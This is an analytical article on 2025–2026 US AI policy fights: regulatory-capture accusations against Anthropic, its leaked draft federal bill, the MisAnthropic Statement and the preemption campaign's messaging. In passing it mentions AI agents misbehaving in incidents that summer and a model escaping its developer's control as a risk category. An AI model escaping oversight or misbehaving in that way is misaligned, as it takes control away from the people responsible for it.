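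Staying out of a political fight can look self-interested too. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign a public letter supporting open models, which nearly every other big AI company signed. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, in The American Conservative, took this as a sign that the company wanted to control the technology and shut out competitors. Anthropic was hardly neutral, since it was also lobbying for compulsory safety tests at the time, but a quieter Anthropic probably wouldn't have satisfied such a critic.

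### What it means for Anthropic's allies

Leicht doesn't advise nonprofits directly, but his argument implies that a group relying on Anthropic's findings takes on the suspicion attached to them. It would do better to have someone with no stake in the company check the findings first. Senator Blumenthal cited the hacking report without waiting for such a check.

Money is a clearer case. Leicht warned that political funds shouldn't "grow too heavy on a single lab" and guessed that Anthropic might give to Public First, which it did a few months later. After the first gift, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly disclosed donor. Anthropic had barred the use of its $20 million to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million or more that Public First Action had passed to super PACs must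 have come from other donors, who have chosen to stay anonymous. This makes the group look more dependent on Anthropic than it may be.

Leicht's argument allows for groups to keep different distances from Anthropic. In February 2025, he had already suggested in his essays on *Political Strategy* that a more varied field would be "less strategically vulnerable". If some groups work with Anthropic and others attack it, a scandal at the company won't discredit them all.

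The most serious objection to keeping a distance from Anthropic is that the coalition could lose the only large AI company willing to back a bill. Leicht grants that Anthropic's backing has been useful because it let legislators assume a bill wasn't too extreme. But he thinks SB 53 would probably have passed anyway. He also expects that AI laws will increasingly pass because one side has defeated the other, and that a moderate company's support won't matter much when they do.

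He is probably right about the legislature, since the state senate voted unanimously months before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Governor Newsom's signature was less certain. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and a company's statement that it can live with the rules is most useful to a governor who worries about driving companies away. Nobody has shown that the endorsement changed Newsom's mind, but a campaigner with a bill on a governor's desk would still be taking a risk by telling Anthropic to keep quiet.

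The other problem is that reputations recover slowly, and Anthropic expects AI to transform the world within a few years. Leicht admits that over so short a period there is "very little upside" in changing course, since the sceptics won't believe the company anyway, but he is planning for a longer fight. A nonprofit trying to pass a law this year therefore has little reason left to want Anthropic out of politics, though it still has reason to avoid depending on the company's money.

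### Conservatives who want AI restricted

Leicht also wondered who would listen to a "slightly more thoughtful tech company" in a polarised country. He thought perhaps five Democratic senators would, but no populists of either party. Conservatives have mostly reacted as he expected.

Many of those who kept their distance from Anthropic agreed with it on preemption. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Marjorie Taylor Greene ended up on the same side as Bernie Sanders against the 2025 moratorium. When Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Josh Hawley objected, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*.

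They still objected to the company's politics. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, Rasley dislikes the "headlong rush" to develop AI, but he also rejects the people Amodei would like to oversee it. He would be less worried by a model that put the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values. In May 2026, O'Neil complained in the Daily Signal that Anthropic worked with a "censorship industrial complex" of left-wing experts on extremism. Neither objection depends on the claim that Anthropic wants rules to keep out competitors.

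Joe Allen, who used to report on AI for Bannon's podcast, attended FLI's meeting in New Orleans. Allen, who opposed the whole AI industry, told Nguyen that people thought of Musk's Grok as the "based" AI and Anthropic as the "woke" one, and that he found the labels meaningless.

Humans First, the campaign that CAIS set up and Allen helped to start, came closest to making separation from Anthropic a condition of support. In March 2026 it asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI". Spitfire News reports that the term covered eleven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, and anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. The pledge was for politicians, though, and it treated Anthropic no worse than the other companies.

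There is no public record of a conservative group refusing to work with a safety nonprofit until the nonprofit broke with Anthropic. FLI kept companies out of the New Orleans meeting, but Javorsky said that was FLI's own choice, not a demand from the conservative guests. Conservatives also did not insist on donors unconnected to the company. Humans First accepted its loan from CAIS, which had received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the funder backed by Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz.

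### Humans First changes its image

Humans First is also the group that came closest to distancing itself from its allies because of attacks on them. It began with a left wing and a right wing, the latter led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. She got the job partly because Steinhauser had recommended her.

Critics on the right soon found the link to CAIS and called Humans First a front for effective altruism, the movement that Krishnan had attacked in October. In April 2026, about a month after its launch, the group relaunched as a purely conservative organisation under Kremer, and its left wing began to split off. Transformer reports that the criticism seems to have played a significant part in this. Kremer gave a practical reason, telling the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left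 and right "operate in completely different ways". She also said the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was.

Both explanations could be true. In either case, Humans First was moving away from progressives and effective altruists. It had already put Anthropic on its list of companies whose money politicians should refuse, so it had no relationship with the company to end. The attacks on Humans First resemble those Krishnan and Sacks made on the wider movement in the autumn of 2025, but nobody involved has said that the October charge prompted the relaunch.

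Transformer found that the conservative criticism got, if anything, worse after the change of image. Humans First's open opposition to Anthropic had not protected it from Sacks either. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that he called the group "a censorship power play" half an hour into its March meeting in New York.

Distance from Anthropic did not make these conservatives want milder rules either. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. This is very close to the system Sacks mocked in August as Amodei's "DMV for AI".

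In September the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the effective altruist network.

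Anthropic had been trying to distance itself from that movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," but the memo named her anyway.

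## How safety advocates came to make a capture charge of their own

On 16 October 2026, a year and two days after Sacks's post, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates, including some whom Sacks had treated as the company's helpers, attacked the bill as too weak. A month later the leaders of several safety groups signed a statement saying that Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Like Sacks, they were accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, but they thought it wanted too little regulation rather than too much.

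### What the leaked draft proposed

The 37-page draft was unfinished. Its findings section was blank, its title was still in brackets and it didn't name Anthropic, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). But an Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports.

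Under the draft, the Commerce Department would regulate companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations. The department could seek to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror those in California's SB 53. But SB 53's thresholds determine which risks a company must write about. The draft's determined when the government could step in, and a threshold that is tolerable for a reporting requirement may be much too high for an emergency power.

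Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The evaluator, whom the developer pays, has 72 hours to warn Commerce of an imminent risk. Commerce must then build its own case and take it to a federal court in Washington. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official may suspend it. If the evaluator thinks the danger is a year away, Commerce can't use the procedure.

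Evaluators would examine the largest developers' models every 180 days. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. It would have left in place state laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection.

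### The comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with a bill already before Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors had taken the bill out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

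The most detailed comparison is in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* by Shakeel Hashim (2026), who writes for Transformer, a publication about AI politics.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, in two tiers, with a $500 million revenue test | Frontier developers, with duties that grow with their size |
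| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Must meet standards and licensing requirements |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | No blocking power among the main duties its sponsors listed |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides them, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides them, without that further restriction |
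| State laws on child safety | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place |
| Company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research | Better provisions, in Hashim's view | Weaker on these points, in Hashim's view |

The two texts treat most state safety laws alike, and both would displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's newer SB 315. Anyone who attacked Anthropic only for wanting preemption would have had to attack FRONTIER too, and some people had. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when Obernolte and Trahan released a forerunner of FRONTIER in June, with a three-year override of state laws, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

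The texts differ more in what the public would get in return for losing those state laws. Anthropic's draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Congress is slow to pass new laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills cleared by House committees that summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

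Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had defended Anthropic's legislative record against Sacks the year before, gave a more mixed verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He judged the draft stronger than FRONTIER in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would wipe out so much state law. This criticism from a former defender was damaging to a company whose reputation rested on supporting regulation.

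### "Viscerally angry"

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, and a recent ally that had also supported the law was now offering to trade it away.

Calvin made two legal objections to the draft. First, it required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it running. Second, because the draft also restricted the states, it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. The second objection is more serious because it means the draft would be worse on this point than having no federal law.

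Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, argued that if anyone can certify themselves as an evaluator and the developer chooses whom to hire, evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies had much the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to grade the banks' own mortgage securities. The agencies had this incentive despite their official recognition, so FRONTIER's licensing requirement might not solve the problem either.

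Hashim thought the draft looked like Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He found the timing especially bad. FRONTIER dated from June and July, before incidents of AI agents misbehaving that summer had made stronger laws politically possible. By October stronger state laws were on the way, and Anthropic was offering Congress a text that would stop them. The critics Hashim cited included Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act.

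But Hashim thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a capricious government that had targeted it, and that beating competitors had little to do with it. After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic would naturally want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. That is self-interested, but the public might want it too, since a government that can halt any model at will can use that power to punish its critics.

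### The company's answers

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days that policymakers had asked to see the company's published framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out much of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply and argues with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

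He conceded the most on preemption. He said the company had always wanted it to be narrow and would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. That is probably true, so the safety groups may eventually have to choose between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law.

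He conceded less on blocking. He compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and said that courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a large power, though not one so high that the power is never used. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He also thought the comparison understated the danger, because a factory accident is an ordinary harm while losing control of an advanced AI might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

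Cimino defended the thresholds as California's own, but agreed that it was probably time to look at them again.

Calvin wasn't satisfied, and he published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that fit poorly with its warnings. The list included the draft bill, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe.

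Amodei replied directly in October, praising Calvin's work but disagreeing with most of his list. Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including supporting SB 53 and refusing the Pentagon's terms. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

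He went further in early December in a long post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He took responsibility for two mistakes, saying that Anthropic should not have packaged its ideas to look like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft himself because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law, whereas he had spent hours a day for several weeks on the text of SB 1047.

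This is believable, but it doesn't help the company much. Congressional offices had the draft whether or not the chief executive had read it, and an office looking for an easy bill could have introduced it.

Amodei also defended sending the decision to a court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't have to follow a disciplined process and may end up approving them too easily. An agency that must justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous, so in his view a rule that sounds lenient can turn out strict. This argument has some merit, but it supports judicial review in general, and Calvin's complaint was about what the judge would have to consider. Anthropic could keep the court's role and still require the judge to weigh the danger to the public of leaving a model in use.

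Amodei wasn't sure that the promised revision would be bill text, and said Anthropic might instead publish a looser framework for legislators to borrow from. He said the company would support bills that require internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself, and the power to delay unsafe releases. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. If Anthropic sticks to that, it has given up the part of the draft that its critics hated most. Even so, his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

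### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic went public between Amodei's October and December replies. It raised more than $81 billion on 19 November, the largest initial public offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had released a statement it had organised against the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, while racing to build it first. They say the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

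The signatories were an unusual mix. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, signed alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project and three leaders of PauseAI. Other signatories included Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and Joe Allen, a populist critic of the whole AI industry. Guillaume Verdon, who helped found effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. That movement wants AI to advance as fast as possible and opposes most attempts to regulate it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) highlighted his name and that of Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

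The signatories can't all have meant the same thing by "self-serving regulation". The statement gives no example, names no bill and doesn't say whether Anthropic's preferred rules are too strict or too weak. A safety campaigner would naturally think of the leaked draft, while a defender of open models could just as easily think of rules that make those models harder to release, which was Sacks's complaint in July. The vague phrase probably widened the coalition, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence for either version of the charge.

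Some signatories had other priorities. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the next day in So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, that he was less interested in lobbying than in whether Anthropic behaves as its leaders' beliefs require. He argued that someone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make this seem necessary.

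Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to the statement. In a December post answering a critic of the company's record on regulation, Amodei addressed some of the same issues and asked safety advocates not to automatically dismiss Anthropic's views as corporate interest.

### Who didn't sign

Four of the coalition's seven organisations had leaders on the list as it stood on 18 November. Nobody from Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) or the Alliance for Secure AI was on it, nor were Wiener and Bores. LawAI, whose Charlie Bullock had criticised the draft, was also missing.

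Hendrycks has said that some groups, which he did not name, privately agreed with the statement but held back because they feared for their relationships or funding.

His claim is plausible. Anthropic and its early investors are important sources of money for AI safety work, and a group that wants the company's help with next year's bills has a reason not to call it reckless just before its share sale. But the claim also suits the person who organised the statement, because it counts absent groups as silent supporters, and nobody can check with those groups unless they are named.

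Encode fits the charge least well. It says it takes no corporate money, and Calvin had already attacked Anthropic by name, in stronger language than most signatories ever used, so fear of the company evidently hadn't kept him quiet. He may have thought that criticising a particular clause would achieve more than declaring the company unsafe, especially after Amodei had answered him and Cimino had promised changes. ARI fits better, since its president co-founded Public First Action, which had accepted $40 million from Anthropic. That gave ARI a motive for not signing, but it doesn't show whether ARI agreed with the statement.

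Other groups may simply have disagreed with it. A person can think the draft was bad but still consider Anthropic safer than its rivals, or not want to share a platform with Beff Jezos.

### Too much regulation, or too little

Sacks said Anthropic wanted heavy rules that would crush startups, while the safety advocates who attacked the draft said Anthropic wanted light rules that would fail the public. Both criticisms could be true of the same bill, since it could cover too many companies and still require too little of the biggest ones. They contradict each other only if both are about how much regulation Anthropic wants overall.

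The leaked draft is a good test of both charges because Sacks attacked it too. He objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. A startup that had trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and earned $40 million a year would have no duties under SB 53, but the draft would make it a frontier developer. Anthropic would choose its own evaluators, and the government would struggle to stop its models. If the startup's duties were expensive, both charges would be true, because the draft would impose new costs on the startup while giving the public little protection.

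The safety advocates have the stronger argument. The draft had two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, which presumably spares a startup like this one the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does. Anthropic would pay far more for evaluations every 180 days than a startup would for lighter reporting. Sacks was right that a compute threshold becomes outdated, but a small amendment could fix that. The weak evaluators and the one-sided instructions to the judge, however, undermined the bill's purpose.

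Fixing those weaknesses would strengthen Sacks's complaint, so Anthropic could hardly have accommodated one group of critics without displeasing the other. Licensing evaluators would make audits more expensive, and a Commerce Department that could stop a release without going to court would look much more like his "DMV for AI". Preemption, the clause that most angered safety advocates, was also the closest to what the Trump administration had wanted since 2025.

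Amodei complained in December that both sides had attacked Anthropic over SB 1047 too. Such attacks don't show that a company holds a sensible middle position, though companies often cite them to suggest it. A company that wrote rules both unfair to small competitors and useless to the public would also draw attacks from both sides.

To prove capture on Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, the safety advocates need to show that Anthropic knowingly turned policy away from the public interest. Nobody introduced the draft, so no policy has changed and this was at most an attempt. Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was better than nothing, which puts it near the border of what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. Anthropic clearly stood to gain from the limits on blocking. There is much less evidence that it knew the public would lose, and Cimino's promise to revise the text doesn't settle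 whether it did. Hashim thought it shouldn't have taken a public outcry to get that promise.

Some of Anthropic's conduct in the states also counts against the charge. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the company broke with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Amodei says Anthropic pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Massachusetts and four other states, and played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. If he means SB 315, the leaked draft would have overridden a law that Anthropic had just helped to pass. A company with a careful plan to weaken regulation would probably not put that effort into state laws. It seems more likely that Anthropic's policy team in Washington was working from different assumptions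 than its colleagues in the states, which is roughly what Amodei's account of an unread draft implies.

### Did one charge lead to the other?

The safety advocates' charge came a year after Sacks's and used some of the same ideas, but the record points to causes other than his charge. Calvin, Bullock and Hashim were reacting to the text of the leaked draft. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement, which doesn't mention Sacks, wrote that they were acting "in light of its public offering". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement the same way.

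CAIS also had complaints that did not come from him. It had called SB 53 a weaker sequel before he posted. In early 2026, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* warned in the CAIS newsletter of a vicious cycle in which loosened commitments speed up AI development, which then pushes companies to loosen them further. This warning became the statement's point about weakened pledges. PauseAI and Mikhail Samin, who also signed the statement, had been accusing Anthropic of obstructing strong laws for even longer.

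Critics of AI regulation were already making the capture accusation in 2024, before Sacks did. Amodei recalls that it led him to read public choice theory, the branch of economics that includes capture theory, while he was working on SB 1047 that year. He decided that capture was real in some industries but that the critics' way of applying it to AI made almost no sense.

Mowshowitz's writing is the most useful evidence because he judged both charges in public. In October 2025 he found Sacks's version laughable. A year later he wrote that the leaked draft's limits on blocking looked like Anthropic "choosing to prioritize their business interests". The draft had changed his mind about the company, but he still disagreed with Sacks. He wanted more regulation, and his complaint was that Anthropic had asked for too little.

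Sacks may still have made the accusation easier to make. Reporters and investors had heard for a year that Anthropic's warnings were a business strategy, so they would have needed little explanation of a phrase like "self-serving regulation". People who already distrusted the company for the reasons Sacks gave could sign without changing their minds. No signatory has credited him with this.

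## Whether advocates changed their message

Between Sacks's post and the row over Anthropic's draft bill, the coalition put most of its public effort into opposing preemption. It fought an attempt in Congress in November 2025 and then an executive order, and in June 2026 its leading groups turned down a much more generous offer. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI had campaigned on the same subject in the months before the charge, so their earlier letters and adverts are a fair baseline for judging whether their message changed.

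Campaigners visibly change their message when they name a different opponent, put different harms first or choose different speakers. A group that felt exposed by the charge could adapt by talking less about catastrophe, since Sacks had called such talk fear-mongering, and by attacking AI companies harder to show that it wasn't working for one.

### The campaign before the charge

Most of the coalition was already warning about harm to children and criticising Big Tech before the charge. In May 2025 the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, Encode and two other groups led 77 organisations in a letter against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They told Congress that they knew "what this would mean for our children" (Common Sense Media, 2025), and their examples included sexualised AI companions and social media recommendation algorithms. Adam Billen of Encode blamed "Big Tech",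 which he said could already stall laws in Congress and now wanted to stop the states from passing them too.

ARI mostly worked through state legislators and other advocacy groups. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names ARI and Encode among the organisers of a June letter from 260 state legislators. ARI also helped assemble more than 130 advocacy groups, whose main concern was children's safety online.

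The Alliance for Secure AI was the exception, because it did talk about extinction. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two adverts the Alliance ran around Washington at the end of June. The advert on Fox News and Newsmax showed Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, asking Elon Musk for the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon then warned that tech workers would lose their jobs. The advert on MSNBC and CNN showed the podcaster Ezra Klein and Bernie Sanders both talking about jobs. That month Steinhauser also made a states' rights argument for the Alliance, telling The Texas Tribune (2025) that states had a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens and served as laboratories for new laws.

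### The defence bill and the executive order

Sacks helped lead the next attempt at preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that he and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. In late October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) had reported that an industry-backed group planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. On 18 November, Trump called for a single federal standard.

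The next day the administration circulated a draft executive order that repeated the charge almost word for word. Its drafters blamed the laws in California and Colorado on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*), though they didn't name Anthropic. They also wrote that SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks (Transformer, *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*). The accusation was now close to becoming official policy and covered everyone who had campaigned for SB 53, so this was when the coalition was most likely to answer it together.

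More than 250 organisations, including Encode and the Alliance, wrote to congressional leaders that same day in a letter organised by the progressive group Demand Progress. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) opens with hiring, housing, healthcare and policing. It then turns to chatbots that had sexualised conversations with minors or encouraged them to hurt people, and to deepfakes of women and girls. Cyberattacks and biological weapons appear only at the end of a long sentence about possible abuses. The letter doesn't mention Anthropic, Sacks or regulatory capture. Most of the signatories had probably not seen the draft order, which carries the same date, so their silence about the charge that day means little.

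People who had seen the order didn't repeat the charge either. In a statement that Hendrix quotes, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, called the order a free pass for the administration's "tech billionaire buddies". Other opponents of preemption blamed Big Tech for the defence bill plan. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), Sacha Haworth accused Big Tech of wanting a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to colleagues that Big Tech was undermining "states' rights" and endangering children and workers (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

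ARI hadn't signed the Demand Progress letter but ran its own campaign with much the same content. In a statement that MacKenzie published as *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, ARI's director, Eric Gastfriend, complained of a last-minute push to void laws "covering kids, workers, and consumers". On 2 December, Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, then credited the outcome to parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers, and said Americans didn't want "a rules-free zone for Big Tech", as MacKenzie reports in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

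Sacks's side accused the advocates of working for a technology company that wanted regulation, and the advocates accused Sacks's side of working for technology companies that didn't. Since the advocates never mentioned Anthropic, voters and legislators who followed only this campaign would have had no reason to connect it with the company.

Trump signed a revised order on 11 December. It dropped the phrase about regulatory capture and the attack on SB 53, but still cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as a bad example. Nobody involved has publicly explained the deletions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the administration had delayed the order after the draft leaked and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected.

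The new text also required Sacks and another adviser to write a federal framework that would not override state child-safety laws. This may be a victory for the advocates' main argument, but the exemption applies only to the legislation the two advisers were to propose. The order also set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not protect child-safety laws from those suits. It still requires the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information, a description the administration could easily apply to SB 53.

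### What changed between the two campaigns

Advocates blamed the same opponent before and after the charge. Encode was already blaming Big Tech in May, five months before the charge, and ARI was doing so in December. Some of the wording also stayed the same. The privacy group EPIC (2025) quotes two passages from a May 2025 letter from Demand Progress, about the failures of Congress and the good work of the states, and both reappear in the November letter.

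A letter with 250 signatories contains only what all of them can accept, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them most wanted to say. This matters most for Encode, because its contribution to the November campaign is harder to separate from that of its allies. But what Encode itself said in May is consistent with the letter, and there is no sign that it dropped an argument about catastrophe between May and November.

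The Alliance came closest to changing which harms it put first. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs cut with AI as a contributing factor. The count had passed 127,000 by April, according to the encyclopedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. But both of the group's June 2025 adverts had already mentioned jobs, so the website shifted the emphasis of an existing message. The shift came after the charge, but nobody has said that the charge caused it.

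The clearest change was in who spoke. Three groups of opponents wrote to Congress both before and after October 2025.

| Who wrote | Before the charge | After the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations convened by Demand Progress | More than 140 in May | More than 250 in November |
| State legislators | 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent in June | 103 Republicans, 176 Democrats and one independent in November |
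| State attorneys general | 40 in May | 36 in November |

More organisations joined the campaign, but they represented the same kinds of people as before. Demand Progress had titled its May release *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). In November, *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) put parents' groups first, but parents and children had been central to Encode's letter all along. Faith leaders weren't new either, since Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* listed evangelical groups among the opponents in the summer. The four missing attorneys general are too few to mean much, and Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes their second letter as a short follow-up to the first.

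ARI promoted two letters from state legislators. By its count, Republicans fell from half of the signatories in the June announcement to 37% in *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Sacks had spent October describing state AI laws as a Democratic project, so this drop would be expected if the charge had made the issue more partisan.

The drop in Republican signatures followed the regulatory-capture charge, but Trump's endorsement of preemption on 18 November is a likelier cause. MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) dates the second letter to 24 November. Republicans who signed it were publicly contradicting the president, whereas those who signed in June were opposing a clause in a budget bill. The organisers may also have had less time to collect names, but 103 Republicans still signed.

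### Why the campaign led with children and jobs

Polls gave campaigners a good reason to talk about everyday harms. Zeff had cited a study in which voters worried more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe. In March 2026 a conservative coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, joined the campaign for tougher AI rules, with child safety as its main cause. The Daily Signal's *Pro Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) cites an OnMessage Strategies poll from that month in which 77% of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no AI restrictions. The question almost guaranteed that result, because few people would choose "no restrictions" over protecting children.

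Safety rules for AI were popular, so unpopularity can't be the reason catastrophic risk slipped down the list. The signatories of the November letter cited a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans want to keep rules on AI and data security. A poll of Californians from around the time of the charge found that 77% wanted the government to make AI companies test their systems for safety and plan how to reduce harm. People can support safety tests without worrying much about extinction. A group campaigning for rules on frontier models therefore had public support, even if those rules weren't what voters cared about most.

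The makeup of the alliance against the moratorium explains more. It included teachers' unions, evangelical Christians, and followers of Bannon and Sanders. These groups don't agree about superintelligence or much else, but they could all object to a company harming a child and to Congress stopping a state from doing something about it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these allies didn't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

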